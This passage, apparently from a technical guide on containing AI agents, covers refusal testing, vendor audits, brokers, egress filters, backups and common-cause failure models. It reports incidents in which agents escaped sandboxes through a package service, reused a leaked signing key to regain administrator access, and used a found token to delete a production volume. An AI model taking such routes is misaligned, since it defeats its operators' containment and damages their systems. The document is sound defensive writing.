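Simple tests like these would have caught some of the 2026 failures. At Irregular, one attempt to contact an outside address from the test machine would have shown that the internet connection was on. At PocketOS, trying to delete a dummy volume with the stored Railway token would have shown that the token could delete more than web domains. OpenAI's failure was harder to catch because its network controls blocked direct connections. Only the last test in the table resembles the route its agents took, and even that test might have missed the problem, because the package service could have blocked an ordinary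 request and still had the flaw that let the agents through.

OpenAI's timeline shows that a few blocked attempts are weak evidence that a boundary holds. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed, but agents reached the internet about 35 hours later.

### How much a run of refusals proves

Suppose the operator picks forbidden requests at random, and the service would wrongly allow a share *p* of them. The chance that it refuses all of *n* independent attempts is

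(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a service wrongly allowed 1% of the requests it should refuse, the chance of it refusing 300 attempts in a row would be about 4.9%. So if the service refuses all 300, the operator can be about 95% confident that it would wrongly allow no more than about 1% of such requests. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, all of them refused.

With a limit of 1%, the agent might still be able to read 500 files if the payroll folder holds 50,000. An agent looking for a way through can also learn from each refusal and concentrate on the requests that seem most promising, rather than picking them at random, so its chance of success may be far higher than *p*.

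The calculation only works if the attempts differ in ways that could change the result. If a fixed rule decides a request, the operator learns no more from sending it 300 times than from sending it once. Trying to read 300 different payroll files adds little if one rule covers the whole folder. The attempts need to vary the action, the resource, the credential and the route to the service.

Repeating a test helps if identical requests can get different answers, as they did with the Google API keys that Leon deleted, or if a flaw depends on timing.

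Deliberately chosen tests are often better than random ones. Barnett and colleagues wanted to compare their model of AWS's authorization logic with the real engine, but found that random policies and requests were mostly meaningless. So they listed the types of policy and the answers each could give, and tested every combination, about 1,500 cases in all. The model and the engine agreed on every case. The tests also exposed two situations that AWS's public documentation didn't fully describe, so operators who reasoned carefully from it could have misunderstood their own boundary. AWS has since corrected the documentation.

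An operator can use the same approach on a smaller scale by running at least one test of each rule meant to stop the agent, then testing just inside and just outside the rule's edge. For a rule about the `reports` folder, that means testing access to one file in the folder and one in a neighbouring folder with a similar name, such as `reports-old`.

### How long a result stays valid

A passed test shows only that the boundary held when it was tested. Afterwards, a colleague may edit a policy, attach a new role or leave a token on the machine. The vendor may also change something, as when AWS mistakenly widened its policy for support staff or when old Google keys began to work for Gemini. A policy can even become too broad when the customer changes nothing. Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that providers introduce finer-grained permissions over time and that customers often neglect to update their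 policies to use them.

The operator can run some checks whenever a setting changes. AWS says that Access Analyzer checks a new or edited resource policy for outside access within about 30 minutes. This may take up to 24 hours if a notification is lost or the change is to certain organisation-wide policies. The analysis of internal access, which is more relevant to an agent, repeats every 24 hours.

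An agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour, so checking a change before it takes effect is safer. Barnett and colleagues describe an internal Amazon tool that does this for organisation-wide policies. It checks that a proposed change would neither permit anything forbidden nor remove access that Amazon's own programs need.

Checks triggered by the customer's changes will miss changes the vendor makes, so the operator also needs scheduled tests. If a boundary breaks at a random moment, a weekly test will find the fault after three and a half days on average. A company with 10,000 agent runs a week would complete about 5,000 in that time. A daily test would reduce this to about 700. For an agent that could do serious damage, the operator can run a short set of refusal tests before every task, since a few dozen requests take seconds.

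### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic's review of the incidents at Irregular led it to require this kind of test. On 31 August 2026, it published a set of practices and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them. By default, the test environment should have no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and the key for that connection should stay outside the environment. The tester should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

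Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model examines the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the trial closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model can adapt its attempts as an agent would, which random testing cannot do. A failed escape is still limited evidence that the boundary holds, because a later run or a more capable model may find a weakness this one missed.

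Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle. An agent with a solvable task is less likely to probe the boundary, though this check doesn't show whether the boundary holds. One check at the start may not be enough, because a target can become unreachable partway through a run, as happened in the January incident. The operator of an ordinary office agent can take the same precaution by confirming that the permitted tools work before the task begins.

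The practices also require the prompt to state its limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment, and to list the permitted targets and actions. The people or programs monitoring the run can then compare the agent's actions with a written boundary.

Anthropic says it also follows these practices in its own tests. It searched recent transcripts of its internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

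OpenAI has concentrated on automated tests, and is developing tools that use its own models to check regularly whether the security rules of its research systems hold. The tests are meant to cover supporting services and configuration as well as individual systems, which matters because its agents escaped through a supporting service. OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly check whether controls work, and tripwires (decoys that raise an alarm when something touches them). It plans to move towards using AI agents to attack its defences continuously, though it describes much of this as work in progress.

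A smaller operator can copy the basic idea cheaply with a dummy payroll file that no employee or program has any reason to open. A tester can try to open the file to check that access is refused. If the logs show that anyone or anything else has opened it, the operator knows that something has gone outside its intended boundary.

### What a customer can learn about the vendor

An operator learns more by using policy analysis and refusal tests together. If the solver finds that the settings forbid a request but the service allows it, the operator has found a problem that a review of the settings would miss. The agent may be using the wrong credential, the analysis may have left out a policy, or the vendor may be enforcing the settings incorrectly. The operator can rule out the first two causes before reporting an enforcement fault to the vendor.

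Most enforcement flaws will not show up this way, because they occur in systems that customers cannot see. For those flaws, customers have to rely on other evidence about how the vendor works.

Audit reports are the most common kind of evidence. A SOC 2 report, for example, contains an independent auditor's opinion on a company's security controls. One version covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and the other also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Such a report can show that the vendor reviews changes to its software, limits its employees' access and has a process for handling incidents. A customer should check that the report covers the service the agent uses, and read any exceptions the auditor found.

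An audit certificate does not show that a given setting works. An auditor might look at a sample of code changes and confirm that a second engineer approved each one, but this doesn't test whether the storage service will refuse the sales agent's request for `payroll/june.csv`. The audit also covers a past period, and the vendor may have changed the service since. Auditors usually assume that customers configure their own side correctly, so an agent with a wildcard in its policy can overwrite payroll on a certified service. Microsoft's company-wide security programme was more intensive than an audit, and it still missed the serious flaw in Entra ID.

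A vendor's history of disclosed flaws is better evidence of how it responds when enforcement fails. The number of flaws matters less than how long each repair took, whether the vendor told customers, and whether customers had the logs to check for misuse. Microsoft repaired the Entra ID flaw far faster than Google repaired the one in Dialogflow, but Microsoft's customers had no logs of who had read their directory. Two cases are too few to rank the companies, but a customer can ask the same questions about every flaw a vendor has disclosed.

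Customers should also ask the vendor what they may test. Trying a forbidden action in their own account with their own credential is close to ordinary use, although the vendor's terms may restrict large numbers of automated attempts. Looking for a way into other customers' data needs explicit permission. A customer can partly avoid needing that permission by opening two accounts, putting marked dummy data in one, and checking that an agent in the other never receives it. This test might have caught a fault like Asana's, if it had happened to trigger the bug.

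The escape trial that Anthropic recommends is riskier on a vendor's service than in a sealed sandbox, because a model told to break out could succeed by exploiting a flaw in systems that other customers share. An operator should not run one without the vendor's written agreement, and the vendor may well refuse. If it does, the vendor's part of the boundary will have been tested less than the operator's.

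The contract can require the vendor to tell the operator about problems. Many such terms apply only once the vendor has confirmed that somebody took data. An operator relying on the vendor to contain an agent also needs notice of any flaw that could have widened the agent's access, even if the vendor has no evidence of misuse. The contract needs to include a deadline for that notice, access to the logs needed to investigate, and a warning before the vendor changes what an existing key or role can do.

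A small customer may be unable to negotiate these terms, and no contract can make a vendor report a flaw it hasn't found. But the vendor's answers can still help the operator decide, before the agent starts work, which files to store with that vendor. If the vendor won't promise to report enforcement flaws and doesn't log reads, the operator may never learn that an agent has seen the wrong files, and can keep sensitive files elsewhere.

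## What does defense in depth look like when one layer belongs to a vendor?

Testing a boundary and questioning the vendor make it less likely that the vendor's service will approve a request it should refuse, but they can't rule it out. For each harm that matters, an operator needs to know what would still prevent it if the service approved the request. Defense in depth means protecting the same thing with several controls, so that a single failure is not enough to cause the harm. Anthropic concluded that its tests at Irregular had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several.

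### A coding agent with three outside services

Suppose a company runs a booking website and uses an agent to fix bugs in it. One vendor hosts the website's code repository, another provides the cloud account where tests run, and a third hosts the live database of customers' bookings. The agent has to read the code, propose changes, start test machines and query a test database, but it never needs the live database.

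The company most wants to prevent the deletion of the live database and a leak of customers' records. The agent could cause either harm directly. It could also write code that causes the harm later, when the website runs that code with the website's access to the live database.

The access control could fail in any of these ways:

| Failure | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Wildcard policy | The agent's cloud role may do anything to anything in its account |
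| Broad token | A forgotten file in the repository contains a token with full control of the live database |
| Open default | A new table of customer records is open to anyone with the website's public key, which is in the website's code |
| Vendor flaw | The database company's service accepts the test database's credential for the live one |

### Keeping credentials and data away from the agent

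An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. The operator enforces this layer without relying on the vendor, by keeping live credentials off the agent's machine and out of the files it reads. The operator can also withhold real data. If the test database contains only invented bookings, an agent that copies all of it leaks no real data.

In the example, this layer still works if the cloud role has a wildcard, because the live database is elsewhere. It doesn't protect against the forgotten token, because nobody knew to withhold it, or against the open default, because the website's key was never secret. It also fails if the database company accepts the test credential for live data.

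The main drawback of restricting an agent's data and tools is that the agent becomes less useful, because some bugs appear only with real data and coding work needs many tools. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company tried to give agents no secrets when they run in its build system. Installing every compiler and script in a sealed container would have duplicated existing setup and required more outside connections, so GitHub instead gives the agent a read-only view of the host machine's files, with empty folders in place of some real ones. This keeps the tools available, but the agent could also read a secret in any folder that nobody thought to hide.

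### A broker that holds the credentials

The agent still has to use some services that require a credential. A broker is a program that holds the credential for it. The agent sends its request to the broker, which checks it against the operator's rules, adds the credential, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, puts a broker beside each agent to hold its credentials. An audit had found credentials scattered across start-up scripts and settings files, some of which any user of the machine could read. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker but cannot steal the credentials. The broker also limits the rate, destination and size of the agent's requests.

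A broker's rules can be narrower than any scope the vendor offers. The booking company's broker could let the agent propose a code change, start a test machine and query the test database, but give it no way to delete anything. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that also checks details of a request that the cloud's own IAM cannot express. An operator might use such a check to limit how many machines one task can start. In the paper's design, the agent has no standing permission to change anything, and each temporary credential works for only one transaction.

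The broker refuses a forbidden request before the vendor receives it, so it still works when the vendor's check is faulty. But it can't help when the vendor sends the wrong answer to a permitted request, as Asana's server could have done.

A vendor's access control also fails if the agent can bypass it. At PocketOS, the agent found a token in a file and called Railway's API directly. Railway offers a tool server with a fixed list of tools, and Abdelwahab wrote that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other route to Railway.

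The broker can become a confused deputy too, because it holds credentials for many tasks and users. *aiAuthZ* (2026) addresses this by having the user sign each message. The broker links every tool call to the latest message it has verified, applies that user's policy, and allows or denies the call before it takes effect. The broker also runs outside the agent's machine, so an agent that takes over the machine cannot rewrite the policy. Running the broker in another container on the same machine is cheaper, but an agent that breaks out of its own container might reach the broker's credentials.

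The operator has to trust the broker in turn. *CapSeal* (2026) states that its design requires trust in the broker, the policy engine, the store of secrets and the audit system. *Airlock* (2026) reduces the trust required by placing a monitor outside the virtual machine that holds both the agent and the broker, so the monitor's file and network rules also constrain the broker. The design needs a particular security feature in Arm processors, so many operators could not use it on their existing machines.

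### Separate accounts and organisation-wide denials

The booking company can also use isolation boundaries that the cloud vendor provides, such as a separate account that contains only the test machines. A wildcard in the agent's role, or an overly broad default role like AgentCore's, then gives the agent access to nothing valuable.

The vendor enforces the separation between accounts, so a vendor flaw may bypass it. The Dialogflow flaw stayed inside one customer's project, so a separate project would have contained it. The Entra ID flaw crossed between customers, so a separate account would not have helped. Other teams can also weaken the separation, because a policy on a resource in one account can grant access to a role in another. The drawback of a separate account is mainly administrative, since someone has to manage another set of users, bills and logs.

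An organisation-wide policy can block certain actions for everyone in the account. In AWS, this is an explicit deny, so it still applies if a developer adds wildcards to the agent's role or another team shares its storage too widely. It works well for actions the agent never needs, such as editing policies, switching off logs or changing network rules. The list should be short because a mistake in it can stop everyone's work, including an administrator's during an emergency.

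These deny rules apply only inside the cloud that evaluates them. They don't restrict a token for the database company or override that company's default settings. If the cloud vendor's enforcement fails, the deny rules may fail too.

### Controlling where the agent can connect

Egress control could let the agent's machine contact only the broker. The agent then couldn't use the forgotten token or the website's public key, because it couldn't reach the database company.

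The filter should run outside the agent's machine, since an agent that takes over the machine could switch off a filter inside it. This helped OpenAI on 9 July, when an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The network controls ran outside that machine, so they still blocked the agent's direct connection and left the package service as its only way out.

OpenAI now uses two separately enforced network layers for high-risk code, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. Firewalls and gateways enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. If an agent took over one of these services, the cluster's rules should still restrict it.

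OpenAI runs both layers itself. A smaller operator could get a similar separation by combining its own proxy with the cloud vendor's network rules, but only if the agent's cloud role cannot change those rules or start a machine outside them. A wildcard policy would allow both, which is one reason to pair egress control with an organisation-wide denial.

An agent could send data out through any address on the permitted list. GitHub warns that an agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. A rule that permits a cloud vendor's storage address may also permit someone else's storage. A filter around the agent's machine doesn't cover code that the vendor runs elsewhere, such as code in the Dialogflow environment that had open internet access.

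A list of allowed addresses can interrupt work when a new software package or service needs an address that isn't on it. Anthropic has accepted these interruptions and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

### Human approval for what nobody can undo

A person can check a request before it takes effect, but attention is limited. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests is likely to look less closely at the next one. The booking company should therefore ask for approval only when a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as before new code goes onto the live website.

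The approval has to cover every route to the action. Railway's 48-hour delay on volume deletions did not protect PocketOS because, at the time, it applied to deletions made through the dashboard but not the API. *Agent Authenticator* proposes a stricter arrangement in which secure hardware holds the agent's keys and a person approves individual actions, on another device if necessary.

The approver also needs trustworthy information, because an agent that has read a malicious instruction may describe its request misleadingly. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the approver's explanation from facts that the access control system holds, such as the task and the exact permissions requested, instead of from the agent's description.

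Automatic checks can reduce the number of decisions people have to make. In GitHub's design, the agent can read from the repository, but its changes go into a queue. After the agent has stopped, other programs check whether the workflow's author allowed that type of change and whether the changes exceed a limit, such as three pull requests per run. Further checks remove secrets and unwanted content, and only changes that pass every check go through. Because the agent has already stopped, it can't respond to a refusal by trying another way in the same run.

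The booking company can add a human review of each proposed code change. This is the only preventive layer here that deals directly with code that would cause harm once the website runs it. A reviewer can still miss a harmful line, especially in a long change.

### Backups, alarms and revocation

If prevention fails, a backup can limit the damage from a deletion, as long as the agent can't delete the backup too. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the last backup available to PocketOS after the deletion was three months old. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion request also removed backups from view, and Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. PocketOS got its data back, but a customer can't rely on copies that it doesn't control and may not know about.

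The booking company should keep a copy of its database with another vendor, under an identity that neither the agent nor the database's usual administrator account can use. That copy would remain after any of the four failures. It takes up storage, and someone has to try restoring it from time to time. With daily backups, a deletion could still lose up to 24 hours of bookings, and backups don't prevent leaks.

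A delay before deletion is a cheaper safeguard, but it works only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, Railway's 48-hour window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday. An employee who discovers the problem at 9 a.m. on Monday is 15 hours too late.

Alarms shorten the time before someone notices a problem. OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This process could interrupt an intrusion that takes days, like the one at Hugging Face, but not a nine-second deletion. Anthropic has added a faster check to its tests, a program that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The program may not recognise an unusual attempt.

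A decoy credential is an alarm that takes little work to set up. The booking company could put a fake database token in the repository, give it no access to anything, and have the system report any attempt to use it. An agent that searches files for a way around an error, as the one at PocketOS did, might set off the alarm, but the decoy gives no warning if the agent finds a real token first.

After an alarm, the operator needs to cut off the agent's access. A broker helps because the operator can stop the broker immediately, without waiting for a vendor's key revocation to take full effect. That took up to 23 minutes for the Google keys that Leon deleted. The operator must also remove anything that could create new credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

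### Permissions that fit one task

The layers described so far limit what an agent can do with excess permissions. Another approach is to give the agent fewer permissions by choosing a new set for each task. This is easier with agents than with employees, because an agent's task usually arrives as text that a program can read.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a design in which an agent gets a permission only if three checks agree. The employee's department must be entitled to the permission, a classifier must predict from the task description that the task needs it, and no rule may forbid combining it with the other permissions. The data were 600 task descriptions for a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model, on 500 of the descriptions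 and tested it on the other 100, weighting each permission from 1 to 3 by risk.

| Checks in use | Share of weighted permissions removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Department limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Department limits, classifier and rules on combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The baseline for these reductions is an agent with all 15 permissions, so they overstate the benefit for companies that already use roles. The classifier still removed 78.3% of the weighted permissions that remained after the department limits. This left the average task with 4.85 points of permissions out of a possible 31, of which about 0.53 were unneeded.

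The weakness is that 23% of tasks were denied a permission they needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should wrongly deny permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and keep precision, the share of granted permissions that are needed, at 0.90 or above. No tested setting met both conditions. At its standard setting, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, wrongly denied a permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%, while the small model granted an unneeded one in 23%.

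Noyan treats a wrongly denied permission as the safer error, because it gives an attacker nothing to use. That is less reassuring when the agent itself may be the danger, since a blocked agent may look for a way around its limits. If the classifier blocks nearly a quarter of tasks, it will regularly put agents in that position. When a permission is refused, the agent's software should stop and ask a person for it.

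The rules against combining certain permissions seemed worthless while the classifier worked. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut between 11.5% and 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but also blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks there. They cut nothing in the other three departments. Most of the legitimate tasks were blocked because the rules were applied in advance to everything a department might use. Of the 57 tasks blocked, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. A rule that acted only when the agent tried to use the second permission would have allowed those 56 tasks, though Noyan did not test this.

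The data are synthetic, and real tasks may be vaguer. Someone who can influence the task description can cause the classifier to grant too much access. For the booking company, that could be a stranger whose bug report becomes part of the task. But the classifier runs before work starts, so text that the agent reads later cannot change the result.

Sometimes there is no single right set of permissions to predict, because a task can have more than one minimal set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this in about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and in 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The alternative sets always allowed different operations, so choosing between them is a security decision even though each contains no unnecessary permissions. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the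 request.

Existing cloud services can enforce very narrow permissions once those permissions have been chosen. The system in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) generates temporary AWS session policies with a median of three allow statements. An agent that needs to shut down one server gets permission for that action on that server for five minutes. Immediately before the request goes to AWS, a broker checks that the server is no longer handling live traffic.

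Training can also teach an agent to use less of the authority it has. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to choose the least authority each task needed. The rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79% in the training run they selected. Such training is useful alongside other layers, but it does not block excess access. At the lower rate, a company with 10,000 comparable runs a week would still see about 79 errors.

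### Permissions that cost more the longer an agent keeps them

A permission set chosen at the start can become wrong as the agent learns what the task involves. The booking company's agent may need only read access to the code while it looks for a bug, then need write access once it has a fix. Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege" in October 2026. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and gets others temporarily, using up a budget that refills gradually. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its temporary permissions.

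Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

*s* × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions)

In the example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a combination that the operator has forbidden, here untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send or change something outside. *s* is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system refuses to let it add the third, whatever the budget.

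An agent that has read public bug reports has been exposed to untrusted text. After that, borrowing read access to a public repository's code costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds an outside channel, so borrowing both costs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 units if the agent holds both for 20 minutes from the start. In the paper's simulation, an agent that read first and returned its permissions promptly spent 93 units and had write access for only six minutes.

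In a second simulated task, a malicious bug report told the agent to collect private code and publish it. The rising cost stopped the agent after eight private repositories, and the owner received one strange request for 22 more. The system blocked the agent from publishing anything, even after its access to the private code ended, because the agent might still have the code in memory.

These illustrations use assumed numbers and aren't yet backed by experimental results. The time limit protects secrets poorly because copying a file takes seconds. The rule against combinations protects them better if the operator has labelled every tool correctly, but it would also hamper legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository. Every credential also has to come through the system, so the forgotten token in the booking company's repository would defeat it.

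Even so, the proposal addresses a problem that ordinary permissions handle badly. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main gaps in agent authorization. A ceiling on combinations is one way to start filling that gap.

### Failing each source in turn

Suppose the booking company has built all the general layers but not the experimental per-task systems. The table shows which layers would still work after each failure.

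| Layer | Wildcard policy | Broad token | Open default | Vendor flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No live credentials for the agent | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Broker, with human approval for risky requests | Holds | Holds only if egress control closes other routes | Holds only if egress control closes other routes | Stops forbidden requests, but not wrong answers to permitted ones |
| Separate cloud account | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails, because the flaw is at the database company |
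| Organisation-wide denials | Hold for the actions listed | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Egress control outside the agent's machine | Holds if a denial protects the network rules | Holds | Holds | Holds for direct connections |
| Backup with another vendor | Holds against deletion | Holds against deletion | Holds against deletion | Holds against deletion |
| Alarms and fast revocation | Limit the duration | Limit the duration | Limit the duration | Limit the duration if logs show the misuse |

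The cloud vendor's protections work well against the wildcard, the failure closest to them, but do nothing about mistakes at the database company. When the database company's check fails, the remaining protection comes from the broker, the egress filter and the backup, which are all outside it. The broker and the filter also depend on each other. The agent can bypass the broker if there is no filter, and if there is no broker, the filter has to let the agent contact its services directly and can't stop harmful requests to them.

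The company cannot supply every layer itself. The cloud vendor has to provide isolated machines with restricted access to files and networks. The agent's developer is best placed to check tool calls before they execute, limit how often they run, and build a stop mechanism the agent cannot alter. The operator knows the task, so it should set the permissions and decide which actions need approval.

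This division becomes less useful when one company fills several roles. In GitHub's design, the agent, the firewall and the programs that hold the tokens all run in containers on one virtual machine. GitHub also hosts the repository that the design protects. The design puts several barriers in an agent's way, but a customer should still keep something outside GitHub, such as a second copy of the code.

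### When extra layers make things worse

More layers mean more settings, and the earlier evidence suggests that people get many settings wrong. Whether an extra layer can do harm depends on what it is able to do. Let *E* be everything the agent can do now, and *F* everything that a new filter lets through. If the filter only blocks requests, the agent can afterwards do

*E* ∩ *F*

This can never be more than *E*. A badly configured egress filter may be useless, but it doesn't give the agent any new access.

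A broker or a package service is different because it has access of its own. If *P* is what the agent can trick it into doing, the agent can now do

(*E* ∩ *F*) ∪ *P*

A service can become an agent's way out of containment, as OpenAI's package service did. A broker for the booking company should therefore hold as few credentials as possible and offer only a few operations.

Even a layer that only blocks actions can cause trouble indirectly. If it stops legitimate work too often, people will loosen it, like the developer who added wildcards. They may also take less care with permissions because they assume another layer will catch mistakes. GitHub reduces the number of settings people manage by hand. They describe the workflow, and a compiler turns that into permissions, network limits and rules for what the agent can change. A mistake in the description or the compiler could then affect several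 layers, but there are fewer places to look for it.

### What to build first

The booking company has little money, so it should start by greatly reducing what the agent could lose or leak. It can search the agent's machine and the repository for live credentials, revoke any it finds, replace customers' records in the test database with invented ones, and move the test machines into a separate account. This takes some work but no new security product.

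A backup with another vendor should come next, because deletion can destroy the business in seconds and a backup helps whichever control failed. The company should test the backup by restoring it once. A business that worries most about confidentiality, such as a medical practice, should put egress control ahead of the backup, because it can't undo a leak.

The booking company can then block outgoing connections by default and require a person to review code before it goes live. Until it has a broker, the company will have to let the agent contact the repository host and the cloud vendor directly, so the permissions set on those services still matter. It can put off building a custom broker until the agent needs to do something risky and no vendor offers a narrow enough scope for it. If the agent works mainly in a repository, a ready-made system like GitHub's may provide most of what a broker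 would, without the company having to maintain one.

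## How much do extra layers add if they can fail together?

Multiplying the failure rates of several layers gives their combined risk only if they fail independently, so that the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this calculation to AI safety techniques in general. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, while ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion. The layers around an agent are seldom independent. For instance, a wildcard policy may let the agent read every file and also change the network rules that should stop it from sending those files out.

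### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have the same problem with machinery, where one flood can disable a pump and its spare. Their simplest way to account for it is the beta-factor model. Let *p* be the chance that a layer fails to stop a forbidden action, and let β be the share of those failures whose cause defeats every layer at once. With *n* equally reliable layers, the chance that all of them fail is about

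β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The left-hand term is the common cause, and the right-hand term is the chance that all the layers happen to fail separately. For *p* = 0.1, the model gives:

| Layers | Independent failures (β = 0) | One failure in five has a common cause (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of a real system. If failures are independent, a third layer removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. With β at 0.2, it removes only about a fifth, and adding more layers can't bring the risk below β*p*, which is 0.02 here.

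An operator with two layers can often lower the joint risk more by improving them than by adding a third. Halving β to 0.1 lowers the joint risk from 0.026 to 0.018, while halving each layer's own failure rate instead lowers it to 0.012.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats every layer. In the booking company's case, a wildcard policy or a forgotten token would defeat some layers and leave others working, so the model may overstate the risk when there are many layers. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, likewise warns that uncertainties in modelling common causes can lead to overestimates.

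### Programs that failed together

Layers might fail independently if the people who build them never speak to each other. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it.

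Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million test cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests, roughly a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes separately. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but the results can differ when a computer rounds its numbers. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, because isolating the students had not changed what made the problem difficult.

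Access control has difficult parts too. For example, some conditions count as true when a request leaves out the field they check. An engineer writing a cloud policy and another writing a broker's rules could both overlook this.

Some supporters of building several versions of a program attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that redundancy might help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

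Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study tested 48 programs, written by five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs, across languages and agent systems, contained the same geometrical error.

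Redundancy still cut failures by two-thirds, which is worthwhile. A single program failed 387 of the million tests on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131. But multiplying the individual failure rates, which assumes that programs fail independently, would have predicted an average of less than one failure per group, several hundred times too few.

Extra layers may add less protection when a company lets an AI model write its access policies, network rules and broker rules, because AI-written programs tend to share failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote the whole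 group, the figure fell below 30%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when one model introduces a security flaw, similar models may also miss it when they review and test the work. Using a different model for the review should therefore help, but not as much as an independent check would.

### Which requests get past both layers

Intruders choose where to attack, which complicates the use of probability in security. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability still applies because the defender is uncertain about what the intruder will try and whether it will work. They add that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct".

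Their equation for two layers, A and B, shows what multiplication leaves out:

P(both fail) = *Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

*Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are the layers' average failure rates, and θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are their failure rates for each kind of attack. The covariance is positive if the layers tend to miss the same kinds of attack, and negative if each tends to catch the kinds the other misses.

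Suppose half of an agent's forbidden requests use its own role and half use a token it has found. Three possible layers, with invented failure rates, each miss 10% of requests overall:

| Layer | Misses with the agent's own role | Misses with a found token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cloud policy on the agent's role | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| B: organisation-wide denials in the same cloud | 1% | 19% | 10% |
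| C: egress filter that blocks other services | 19% | 1% | 10% |

If the layers fail independently within each kind of request, A and B together miss 1.8% of requests, while A and C together miss 0.19%. Multiplying the layers' average miss rates would give 1% for both pairs. An operator who looked only at those averages would have no reason to prefer C to B, although adding C to A leaves about a tenth as many missed requests as adding B.

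Littlewood and Strigini use "tailored diversity" to mean choosing each layer to be strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. This is more ambitious than separation, which only isolates the layers from shared causes of failure, and it can in principle make them fail together less often than independent layers would. They also describe forced diversity, in which designers deliberately build the layers differently without knowing which weaknesses each will have.

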